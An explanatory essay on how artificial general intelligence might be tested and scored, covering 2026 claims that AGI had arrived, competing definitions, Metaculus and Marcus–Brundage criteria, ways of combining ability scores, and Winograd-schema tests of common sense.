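# Common sense, precision and memory as tests for artificial general intelligence

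## What it means to set a test for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the breadth and skill of human thinking. Laboratories and researchers differ on how much breadth and skill the definition requires, so people who want to judge whether AGI exists yet, or forecast when it will, often use tests. They pick some abilities and agree to call a system AGI once it reaches a stated score, known as a capability threshold, on one or more tests. They usually pick abilities that most adults use without much thought: common sense, care in following a long chain of logic, a fair idea of when they might be wrong, and memory for past events and for how to do things.

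In September 2026 two prominent industry executives declared that AGI was here without naming any such threshold. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that day, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counted this as his second such declaration of the year. He based the earlier one on the popularity of AI agents. Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning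 "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", in a post reprinted by ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026). Nobody can check this claim because it doesn't specify which model reached AGI.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026), published by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The society then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The evidence was patchy, with strong scores in mathematics and in learning unfamiliar games, but only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, the oldest test on the list. The society also pointed out that OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous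 open problem in mathematics within days of the two statements, and that the proof came from a different and more capable internal model. Because a company's best results may come from several systems, a claim that Astra is AGI has to rest on what Astra itself can do.

None of this shows that Huang and Brockman were wrong, because without a test they have claimed very little that could be false. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already had it, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

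### Three ways to define AGI

OpenAI's official definition is economic. Its Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Measuring performance at work makes sense because many people care about AGI for what it might do to work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a preprint that compares definitions of AGI, accepts this reasoning but lists what the Charter leaves open: which occupations count, to what quality, under how much supervision and at what cost. The definition may also measure something other than intelligence, since a machine can displace a worker because it costs less, whether or not it can think.

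OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which would at least be easy to audit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject this kind of test because the iPhone has earned billions and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as having at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities, which they examine with tests adapted from human psychology, and leave out bodily skills and specialised job knowledge. The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a perfect score represents mastery of all ten abilities, which many people with university degrees lack.

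François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, objects to measuring accumulated performance at all. In Aguilera Briones's paraphrase, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks it has not prepared for. On this view, a machine that has absorbed every textbook and answers every exam question may still not be very intelligent if it needed a million examples where a person needs three. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed, similarly complains that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn much better than current systems do.

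These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same machine, and Aguilera Briones shows how. The preprint takes a stylised claim, that the generative systems of the early 2020s were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and runs it through the competing definitions:

- If outperforming people on a chosen set of tasks is enough, the claim can pass, provided everyone accepts the choice of tasks.
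- Under the economic definition the answer is undetermined, for want of evidence that the systems could replace labour broadly.
- Under the well-educated-adult definition the claim fails, because the systems had severe gaps, above all in long-term memory.
- Under Chollet's definition it fails too, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy.

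One person chose the definitions, graded them and ran the comparison, so the comparison is more an illustration than a finding. The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. Astra has since scored far higher on a newer test in Chollet's series, and the last of those verdicts might be different today. But even with better scores, someone who thinks AGI is about replacing labour and someone who thinks it is about learning from few examples could agree on every score and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

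### Why forecasters want a threshold

In 1950, Turing found the question of whether a machine is intelligent too vague to answer, so he replaced it with a test of whether a person can tell the machine from a human being in conversation. Brockman retold the story in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, and agreed with his interviewer that the meaning of AGI is still unsettled.

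Forecasters also need an agreed test. "AGI by 2030" is a forecast only if people who disagreed beforehand can agree in 2031 whether it happened. Otherwise nobody can score it or learn from having been wrong. The Loebner Prize, a long-running contest based on Turing's test, fell short of this standard. MIRI's *What is AGI?*, an early essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the conditions for its $100,000 award only roughly. A program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and images, but the organisers would not fix the exact conditions until a program had won a smaller prize. A forecaster betting on the award would therefore not have known exactly what a program had to do to win it. By contrast, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage proposed ten tasks and specified that success at eight or more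 would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. People may dispute whether a system has completed a given task, but the number required was set in advance.

Writing a test down in advance also makes it harder for sceptics to raise the standard after each success and for AI companies to lower it to fit their latest product. Musser describes how the field used to redraw the line between human and machine after every advance, from chess and Go to chatbots, to keep machines from crossing it. AI companies, by contrast, now try to erase the line.

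People can choose the wrong test for AGI. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, and as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine superintelligence very close. Machines later beat the best human players, but some fifteen years after that MIRI still put AGI several decades off. Newell and his co-authors had acknowledged that there might be a trick to chess, a device that was to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg" and would play superbly without helping to explain how people play. In a similar example from MIRI, a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, without guessing that Google would first map almost every road in fine detail.

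If a forecaster discovers that a test for AGI was a bad one, keeping it means forecasting the wrong event, but replacing it looks like moving the goalposts. Aguilera Briones sensibly suggests announcing the change openly and applying it only to results that are not yet known. He also warns that tests serve different purposes. A forecaster can use a rough measure that tracks a clear trend, a regulator who wants early warning should tolerate some false alarms, and a contract that depends on the arrival of AGI needs a yes or no that both parties will accept.

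### Why common sense, precision and memory

Common sense, precision and memory are appealing tests because they are ordinary in people, and machines were weak at them for a long time. Chess, by contrast, looked like a good test because it is hard for people. An adult knows that a dropped glass bottle will probably break on concrete, can work through a long sum on paper without losing a digit, and remembers who was in yesterday's meeting. A system that writes software all day but forgets each morning what it was working on lacks an ability that nobody would think to check for in a job applicant. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, could solve only about half of a collection of often simple tasks, and that it scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

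However, machines' weaknesses change over time. In the same assessment, GPT-4, a model from 2023, already had full marks for everyday questions like the one about the bottle. Machines may have acquired common sense by then, or the questions may have been too easy to show that they lacked it. Tests based on what today's machines do badly also call for caution more generally, because engineers can work on those tasks and may find ways to do them that differ from how people do them.

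### From a score to an ability

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. OSWorld 2.0, for example, measures how well a model can operate a computer. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on it, compared with 65.7% for the previous model. Most people treat such a score as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want to know, such as whether the model could do an office job. Skill at chess was once used as a proxy for general intelligence.

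How good the proxy is depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A psychologist can test a volunteer's memory by reading out a shopping list in the morning and asking for it back in the evening. But a language model given the same list may get every item right just by reading it, if the list is still in the model's context window (the text and other input that it can attend to at one time). Aguilera Briones writes more generally that a century of using human tests on people shows that examiners can run them consistently, but doesn't show whether the same items measure the same thing in a machine.

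Contamination can spoil even a well-designed test. A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data, so a right answer may come from recall rather than reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes inflate their scores by training on material very similar to the tests. They advise examiners to reword the questions, or write similar new ones, and see whether the score drops.

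A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it inputs and tools and may store information between steps. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with one that kept it. Business Standard stresses that the model was the same in both runs. A test with a threshold of, say, 90% would therefore have to specify the harness for anyone to tell whether Astra had passed.

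### Intelligence and its effects

Suppose a system passes a clean, well-designed test of common sense, precision and memory. We can then ask whether it is generally intelligent, and whether to expect the world to change much as a result. People often treat these as one question, but they need different evidence.

AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution is usually called transformative AI. A system that took over most scientific research and made technology advance many times faster would qualify, even if it could not remember a conversation from the day before. Conversely, a machine might equal a well-educated adult on every test but cost ten times an adult's salary to run. It would be AGI by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, but most employers would not use it. The researchers say that their score does not directly predict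 automation. They also say that some of the most consequential kinds of AI, such as one that could conduct a major cyberattack or one that could do all of AI research by itself, might come before or after AGI.

An economic definition brings the questions closer together but doesn't make them the same. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that machines with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs that people do, and MIRI took this "employment test" as its working definition. Nilsson first wrote of machines performing those jobs, but then relaxed the condition so that a machine only has to be capable of automating a job, even if no one ever uses it that way.

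## How several tests are combined into one threshold

Few people expect a single test to settle whether a system is AGI, so most proposals use several. They then need a rule for turning the results into a verdict. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of tests, because today's AI systems are each strong on some abilities and weak on others. A system that scores 100% on nine tests and 0% on the tenth would fail if it had to pass every test, pass if it had to pass most of them, and have an average score of 90%.

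### Passing every test

Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts and later see how accurate they were, has two well-known questions about the arrival of AGI. Each has four criteria, and a system that misses one of them fails. The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). In an early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the title did not yet include the word "weakly". The system has to:

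- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, the Loebner contest's award for conversation by text;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
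- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Anthony considers all four easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies on to another forecasting site, only requires that at least some people can do each task. The system has to:

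- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges actively try to expose the machine;
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robotic hands and instructions written for people;
- answer exam questions in dozens of academic and professional subjects, with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average;
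- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems, of the kind that employers use in job interviews, at the first attempt.

Hardly anyone could do all of this. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher who collected both definitions in his notes, thought the harder one looked more like a weak superintelligence than an AGI.

Both questions also require a single "unified" system, meaning one integrated enough, for example, to explain its answer to an exam question or to describe what it is doing while it plays the game or builds the model. Without this requirement, a company could put four specialised programs behind one chat window and claim to have passed.

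When a system has to pass every test, each added test makes success less likely. A system with a 90% chance of satisfying the judges on each of four criteria would have a 66% chance of satisfying them on all four, if the results were independent. One unmet criterion can also delay the overall result for years. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, posted in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained on the easier list. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Those are three different models, so even if Mollick was right about each, none had met all three criteria by itself. A newer model can probably do what the earlier ones did, but someone would have to demonstrate it.

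### Why the Metaculus dates moved

In July 2023 the median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two forecasts, and the obvious explanation is that these releases impressed forecasters.

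Since then the forecast date has mostly moved later. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 21 October 2027 in February 2025, 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025, in October 2027 again two months later, and 23 June 2028 on 20 June 2026. The forecast wait therefore grew from about 20 months in August 2025 to two years in June 2026. The median for the harder question also moved later, from July 2032 in February 2025 to February 2033 in June 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* recorded an even later median, April 2033, in February 2026.

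It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasters had become less impressed with AI. In February 2025 they gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by Christmas, and it didn't. If they had ruled out those months and changed nothing else, their new median would have been the date by which they had originally given a 62.5% chance, which was probably some time in 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was earlier than that. This suggests that progress did bring the date closer, but by less than the passing of time pushed it back. (The comparison is rough, because the forecasters in 2026 were not exactly the same people.)

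The wording probably explains some of the delay. *Montezuma's Revenge* has little commercial value, so companies have no strong reason to fund a formal attempt. The limit of ten SAT exams is awkward for a model trained on much of the internet, because its developer would have to show what was in the training data.

The Loebner criterion is the most awkward because the Loebner Prize was discontinued after the 2019 contest, which had a very different format from earlier years. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, argues that this was the hardest of the four criteria regardless, because it is the only one with an opponent. Judges can change the subject or ask something stranger if they suspect they are talking to a machine, whereas an exam stays the same however well a system does. The test's difficulty therefore depends on how skilled the judges are and how long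 they have, neither of which the criterion specifies. Metaculus's administrators had to work out what the criterion meant from transcripts of old contests.

Although the contest no longer runs, a developer can still settle the question with a credible statement that its system meets the criteria. If people dispute the statement, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Forecasters therefore have to predict what a company will announce and how three people will vote, as well as what AI will be able to do. Someone who believes that a current model could meet all four criteria might still reasonably answer 2028. The fall in the median between 2020 and 2023 is good evidence of what forecasters thought about capability. The small movements since 2025 are much weaker evidence, and aren't a good reason to think AGI is coming closer or moving away.

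### Passing most tests

Marcus and Brundage's list, which requires success at eight tasks out of ten, is more forgiving. They wrote it at the end of 2024 to settle a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Seven of the tasks are things that a competent person or professional might do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
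- write short biographies without making anything up;
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description;
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

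A system with an independent 90% chance of completing each of ten tasks would have a 35% chance of completing all ten, but a 93% chance of completing at least eight. Allowing two failures therefore makes a badly worded task or an unusually harsh judge much less likely to decide the result.

Because a system must complete eight of the ten tasks to pass, one that completed all seven of the more ordinary tasks would still need to produce at least one piece of prizewinning work. Very few educated adults could do that, so the list sets a higher standard than human-level intelligence as most people understand it. Yet a system could pass without being able to follow either a film or a novel, which most people would count as basic understanding. All ten tasks count equally, and a near miss on any of them counts the same as total failure.

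### Adding up the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues give partial credit. Their ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people perform on mental tests. The main method is factor analysis, in which researchers give many tests to many people, look for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and infer that each group draws on a common ability. For example, people who are good at repeating a list of digits backwards are usually good at doing the same with words, and psychologists attribute both to working memory.

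The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). These belong to a smaller number of broad abilities, such as reasoning or visual processing, and general intelligence is at the top. Nearly all the major IQ tests now follow this scheme. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with Marcus and others.

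Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities a maximum of 10 points and add them up, so that 100 means AGI:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
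| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
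| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, and almost two-thirds of the increase came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It scored no better than GPT-4 on speed or on either kind of long-term memory.

The total depends heavily on how Hendrycks and colleagues divide the points within each ability. Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge and is worth 2 points, so a system with none could still score 98. Avoiding hallucinations (confidently stating things that are not true) is worth 4, and both models scored zero on it. No separate item tests calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. They describe the tasks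 and give examples but don't supply a fixed set of questions, so grading requires some judgement and two careful examiners could give the same model different totals.

Adding scores together makes more sense for people than for machines. In people, scores on all these abilities tend to rise together, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Someone who does very well on nine of them is unlikely to score zero on the tenth, so little is lost by adding the scores. Current AI systems don't show this pattern. GPT-5, for example, has full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, which would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

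Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and that it "would be functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They compare the mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

### Penalising weak abilities

The total is the ordinary average of the ten scores when each is a percentage. Mathematicians have a family of averages, called generalised means, that can take more account of low scores. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the generalised mean is

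M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which for GPT-5 is 57%. At p = 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. GPT-5's scores, as fractions, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their square roots average about 0.70, and 0.70 squared is 0.49, so the combined score drops to 49%.

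The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. GPT-5 has at least one score of zero, so its result is 0% both in this limit and for every negative p. As p becomes more negative, the mean approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages the results for every value of p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. He argues that general intelligence requires adequate competence in every essential ability, and that an ordinary average rewards specialists. By his measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give, but this makes little difference.

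A technical choice has a larger effect on some of Fourati's intermediate results. He replaces any zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. GPT-5 has one score of zero, so its true geometric mean is 0%, but his method gives 16%. Using one thousandth instead would have given about 31%. The final figure of 24% is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% with a true zero.

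The measure's behavior near zero is a larger problem. The table below applies the measure, with true zeros, to GPT-5's scores, to two imaginary improvements in its long-term memory storage, and to the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. All figures are percentages.

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Average from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
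| GPT-5 with 1% for memory storage | 57 | 50 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60 | 57 | 54 | 49 | 54 |
| Perfect except for 0% on memory storage | 90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Fourati also tries raising memory storage to 30%, and takes the large increase in the overall score as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest abilities can bring disproportionate gains. That is plausible at 30%, since a system that remembers some of what happened yesterday is much more useful than one that remembers nothing. But raising memory storage to only 1% increases the score from 22% to 36%, even though nobody using the system would notice the improvement. A system with no memory but a perfect mark for everything else also scores 36%, and it would be far more capable. The ordinary average is too lenient towards the system with no memory, but Fourati's measure exaggerates the difference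 between a mark of zero and one just above it.

Fourati offers two kinds of evidence that his measure is more accurate. The first is the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others, which he interprets as a sign that abilities reinforce each other. But abilities can be correlated without depending on each other, just as taller people tend to have both longer arms and longer legs. The second is stronger: research on children indicates that limited working memory can hold back reasoning, although this may not apply to machines.

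His other evidence is that the scores resemble results on difficult benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These are closer to 24% and 7% than to 58% and 27%. But percentages on different tests have no common scale, and one could find a benchmark to match almost any overall score. Fourati's appendix, for example, includes two mathematics contests on which GPT-5.1, a slightly later model, scored 94% and 1%.

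The appendix also applies the measure to 17 published benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, scores 67%. That is nearly three times GPT-5's score, but the two scores don't show how much closer one model is to AGI than the other. GPT-5's score is severely reduced by a zero for remembering things over days or weeks, which none of the 17 benchmarks tests. Fourati cautions that no such percentage can represent progress towards AGI if the tests omit an essential ability.

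### Where one ability ends and another begins

A rule that heavily penalizes zeros also depends on how abilities are grouped. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as separate abilities, and GPT-5 scores 0% on the first and 40% on the second. If they had combined the two into a single long-term memory ability with a score of 20%, the same model's geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities would have been 54% instead of 0%.

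Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Applying Fourati's geometric mean to the parts of reasoning would lower the 70% to 19%. The 60% for auditory processing would fall almost to zero, because GPT-5 got no marks for phonetics, rhythm or music. If abilities are divided finely enough, almost any system will score zero on something, and so would most people. An ordinary average changes much less when abilities are split or merged. GPT-5's would be 61% with the two kinds of memory combined.

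### Reporting a profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties but doesn't calculate a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once. Metacognition includes monitoring one's own thinking, so this framework has an obvious place for calibration, unlike the list of Hendrycks and colleagues.

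Examiners would test an AI system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions its developers had never seen, and an independent group would check the results. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. A percentile is clearer than a mark out of 10 because it compares the system with real people on the same questions.

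Burnell and colleagues present this as a profile, but they come close to a rule for passing. They write that a system behind people on even one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence, so a general system has to keep up on all ten. They describe two possible profiles in which a system does so on every faculty, one above the human median and the other at the 99th percentile, where it matches almost anyone in the sample. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even from the second.

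Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. Half the sample is above the median on any one faculty, but different people make up that half each time. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median on every faculty as matching at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but the system's overall profile would be better than a typical adult's.

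A profile can also hide a missing ability. In this framework, memory includes general knowledge and common sense as well as memory for events and skills. A language model that can state a great many facts but retains nothing from last week might get a respectable memory score if examiners averaged its scores across tasks, the simplest method Burnell and colleagues suggest. Examiners would do better to publish a separate score for each kind of memory.

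The framework has produced no results yet, and its three example profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

The other schemes provide little information about the models of 2026. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the most recent model that Fourati singles out is Gemini 3 Pro. The 57% figure for progress towards AGI is the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

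### Choosing a rule

An ordinary average is a reasonable way to follow progress from one model to the next, because it changes gradually and doesn't depend too much on one test or on how the abilities are divided. It is a poor way to decide whether a system has reached AGI, because enough strength in other abilities can always make up for a missing one. Requiring a system to pass every test prevents this, but then the outcome can depend on a single test, such as a defunct chatbot contest or an old Atari game.

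A better threshold would combine an average with a minimum for each ability. An examiner might require 80% overall and at least 50% on each ability. The amnesiac system, which averages 90% but scores zero on memory, would fail, and it would still fail if its memory score rose to 1%. Each minimum should apply to a broad ability that several tests measure, so that one flawed test can't decide the result. It should also be a level that most educated adults reach, and examiners would have to test adults to find that level, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

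Someone would still have to decide which abilities need a minimum score. GPT-5 would fail this example on speed as well as memory. It scored only 30% on speed, partly because it was slow to react to images and to move a mouse pointer. An employer might not care about the slow pointer if the work was good, but would soon notice that the system had forgotten yesterday's instructions.

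## Tests of common-sense reasoning

Common sense is the unstated knowledge about objects, people and events that everyone relies on. A cook knows to take eggs out of their shells even if the recipe doesn't include that step, and someone who hears that a friend left her umbrella at work can guess that she may get wet on the way home. Hendrycks and colleagues describe common sense as "shared, obvious background knowledge about how the world works". One of their sample questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

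Someone can have common-sense knowledge without applying it every time. A tired man who puts the milk in the oven still knows where milk belongs. A few right answers are good evidence that a person or a machine has the knowledge, but it takes many more to show that they use it reliably. For most of the 2010s, researchers tested only whether machines had common sense, and language models eventually passed these tests. Reliability matters more now that companies want AI systems to work unsupervised.

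### How a Winograd schema works

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example of a sentence that a machine could not understand from grammar alone: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated".

In 2011, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed testing machines with such pairs, and called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge. He disliked Turing's imitation game because a program could do well at it through jokes and evasion. Each question in Levesque's test is about a pronoun and has one right answer, so a program can't do well by changing the subject.

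His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what "it" refers to. A reader can work it out in four steps:

1. Grammar leaves two candidates, since "it" could be the trophy or the suitcase.
2. An object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.
3. The trophy might therefore not fit for either of two reasons: the trophy is too big or the suitcase is too small.
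4. The sentence ends with "too big", so "it" is the trophy.

If the last word changes to "small", the first three steps stay the same but the answer becomes the suitcase. The sentences come in pairs so that a program that always chooses the first noun, or the noun that more often follows "because" in books, gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right. To get both right, it has to connect "big" and "small" with what it means for one thing to fit inside another.

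Levesque also wanted pairs in which the changed word didn't give the answer away. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is a poor test because "fast" appears near "racecar" far more often than near "school bus". A program could find the answer by counting how often the words appear together on the internet, without knowing anything about overtaking.

### How language models beat the test

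At first the test looked as hard as Levesque had hoped. In a 2016 contest with a $25,000 prize, the best program answered 58% of the pronoun questions correctly, compared with about 45% for random guessing.

Language models then made a different approach possible, because they learn to predict text and can therefore estimate how probable a sentence is. In 2018 two Google researchers, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le, replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the version to which their models gave the higher probability. For the example above, they would compare "the trophy is too big" with "the suitcase is too big", each following the first half of the sentence. This method solved about 64% of Levesque's schemas without any rules about size or containers.

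Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues suspected that programs were exploiting accidental clues in the problems, and in *WinoGrande* (2019) they tried to remove those clues. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 new problems and used a language model to convert each into a list of numbers. They then trained many very simple programs on random samples of the problems and tested them on the rest. These programs were too simple for common-sense reasoning, so a problem that most of them solved probably contained a clue in its wording. The researchers discarded the easiest problems and repeated the process.

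People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best language model scored 79%. After training on WinoGrande, the same model scored 90% on Levesque's original schemas. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that results like theirs might exaggerate how much common sense machines have.

Later models narrowed the gap without any special training. OpenAI reported WinoGrande scores of at most 78% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Mollick credited GPT-3 with meeting the easier Metaculus question's 90% requirement, but it fell short at least on this version of the test. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues conceded that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. Their admission carries some weight because two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the challenge, and a third was Gary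 Marcus.

### Passing without the ability

A model can learn to recognise patterns in how people write puzzles. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by showing models only parts of the puzzle sentences. A reader who sees only "because it's too big" can't tell what "it" refers to, but the models still did better than chance on some sets of problems.

Elazar and colleagues also changed the scoring so that a model earned credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right. A model that ignored the changed word could score 50% under the old rule but would score zero under the new one, and random guessing would score 25%. Popular language models of the time, without special training on such puzzles, did no better than chance under the new rule. The result doesn't apply to today's much stronger models, but it shows that stricter scoring can remove most of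 an apparent success.

Contamination is a separate problem. Levesque's schemas were on the internet for years before companies began to train models on much of it, and OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training data. But memorisation doesn't seem to explain much of GPT-3's score, which was only 2.6 points lower on the schemas OpenAI judged uncontaminated. It may have mattered more for later models, because people had more time to post discussions of the puzzles and their answers before those models were trained.

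Modern models can usually explain why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and they can answer newly invented puzzles, which suggests that they don't solve Winograd schemas entirely by tricks. But by the time models could do this, success on the original test was no longer good evidence that they could.

### Full marks for GPT-4

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for common sense, which is fair for what they tested. A person could hardly answer the questions about the glass bottle or the sandwich correctly by luck and then get every similar question wrong.

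However, they put several abilities that most people would call common sense under other headings. Inferring what another person believes, which is central to social common sense, comes under on-the-spot reasoning, and noticing an implausible event in a video comes under visual processing. GPT-4 scored zero on both broader abilities. Its full marks for common sense are for the kind that written questions can test.

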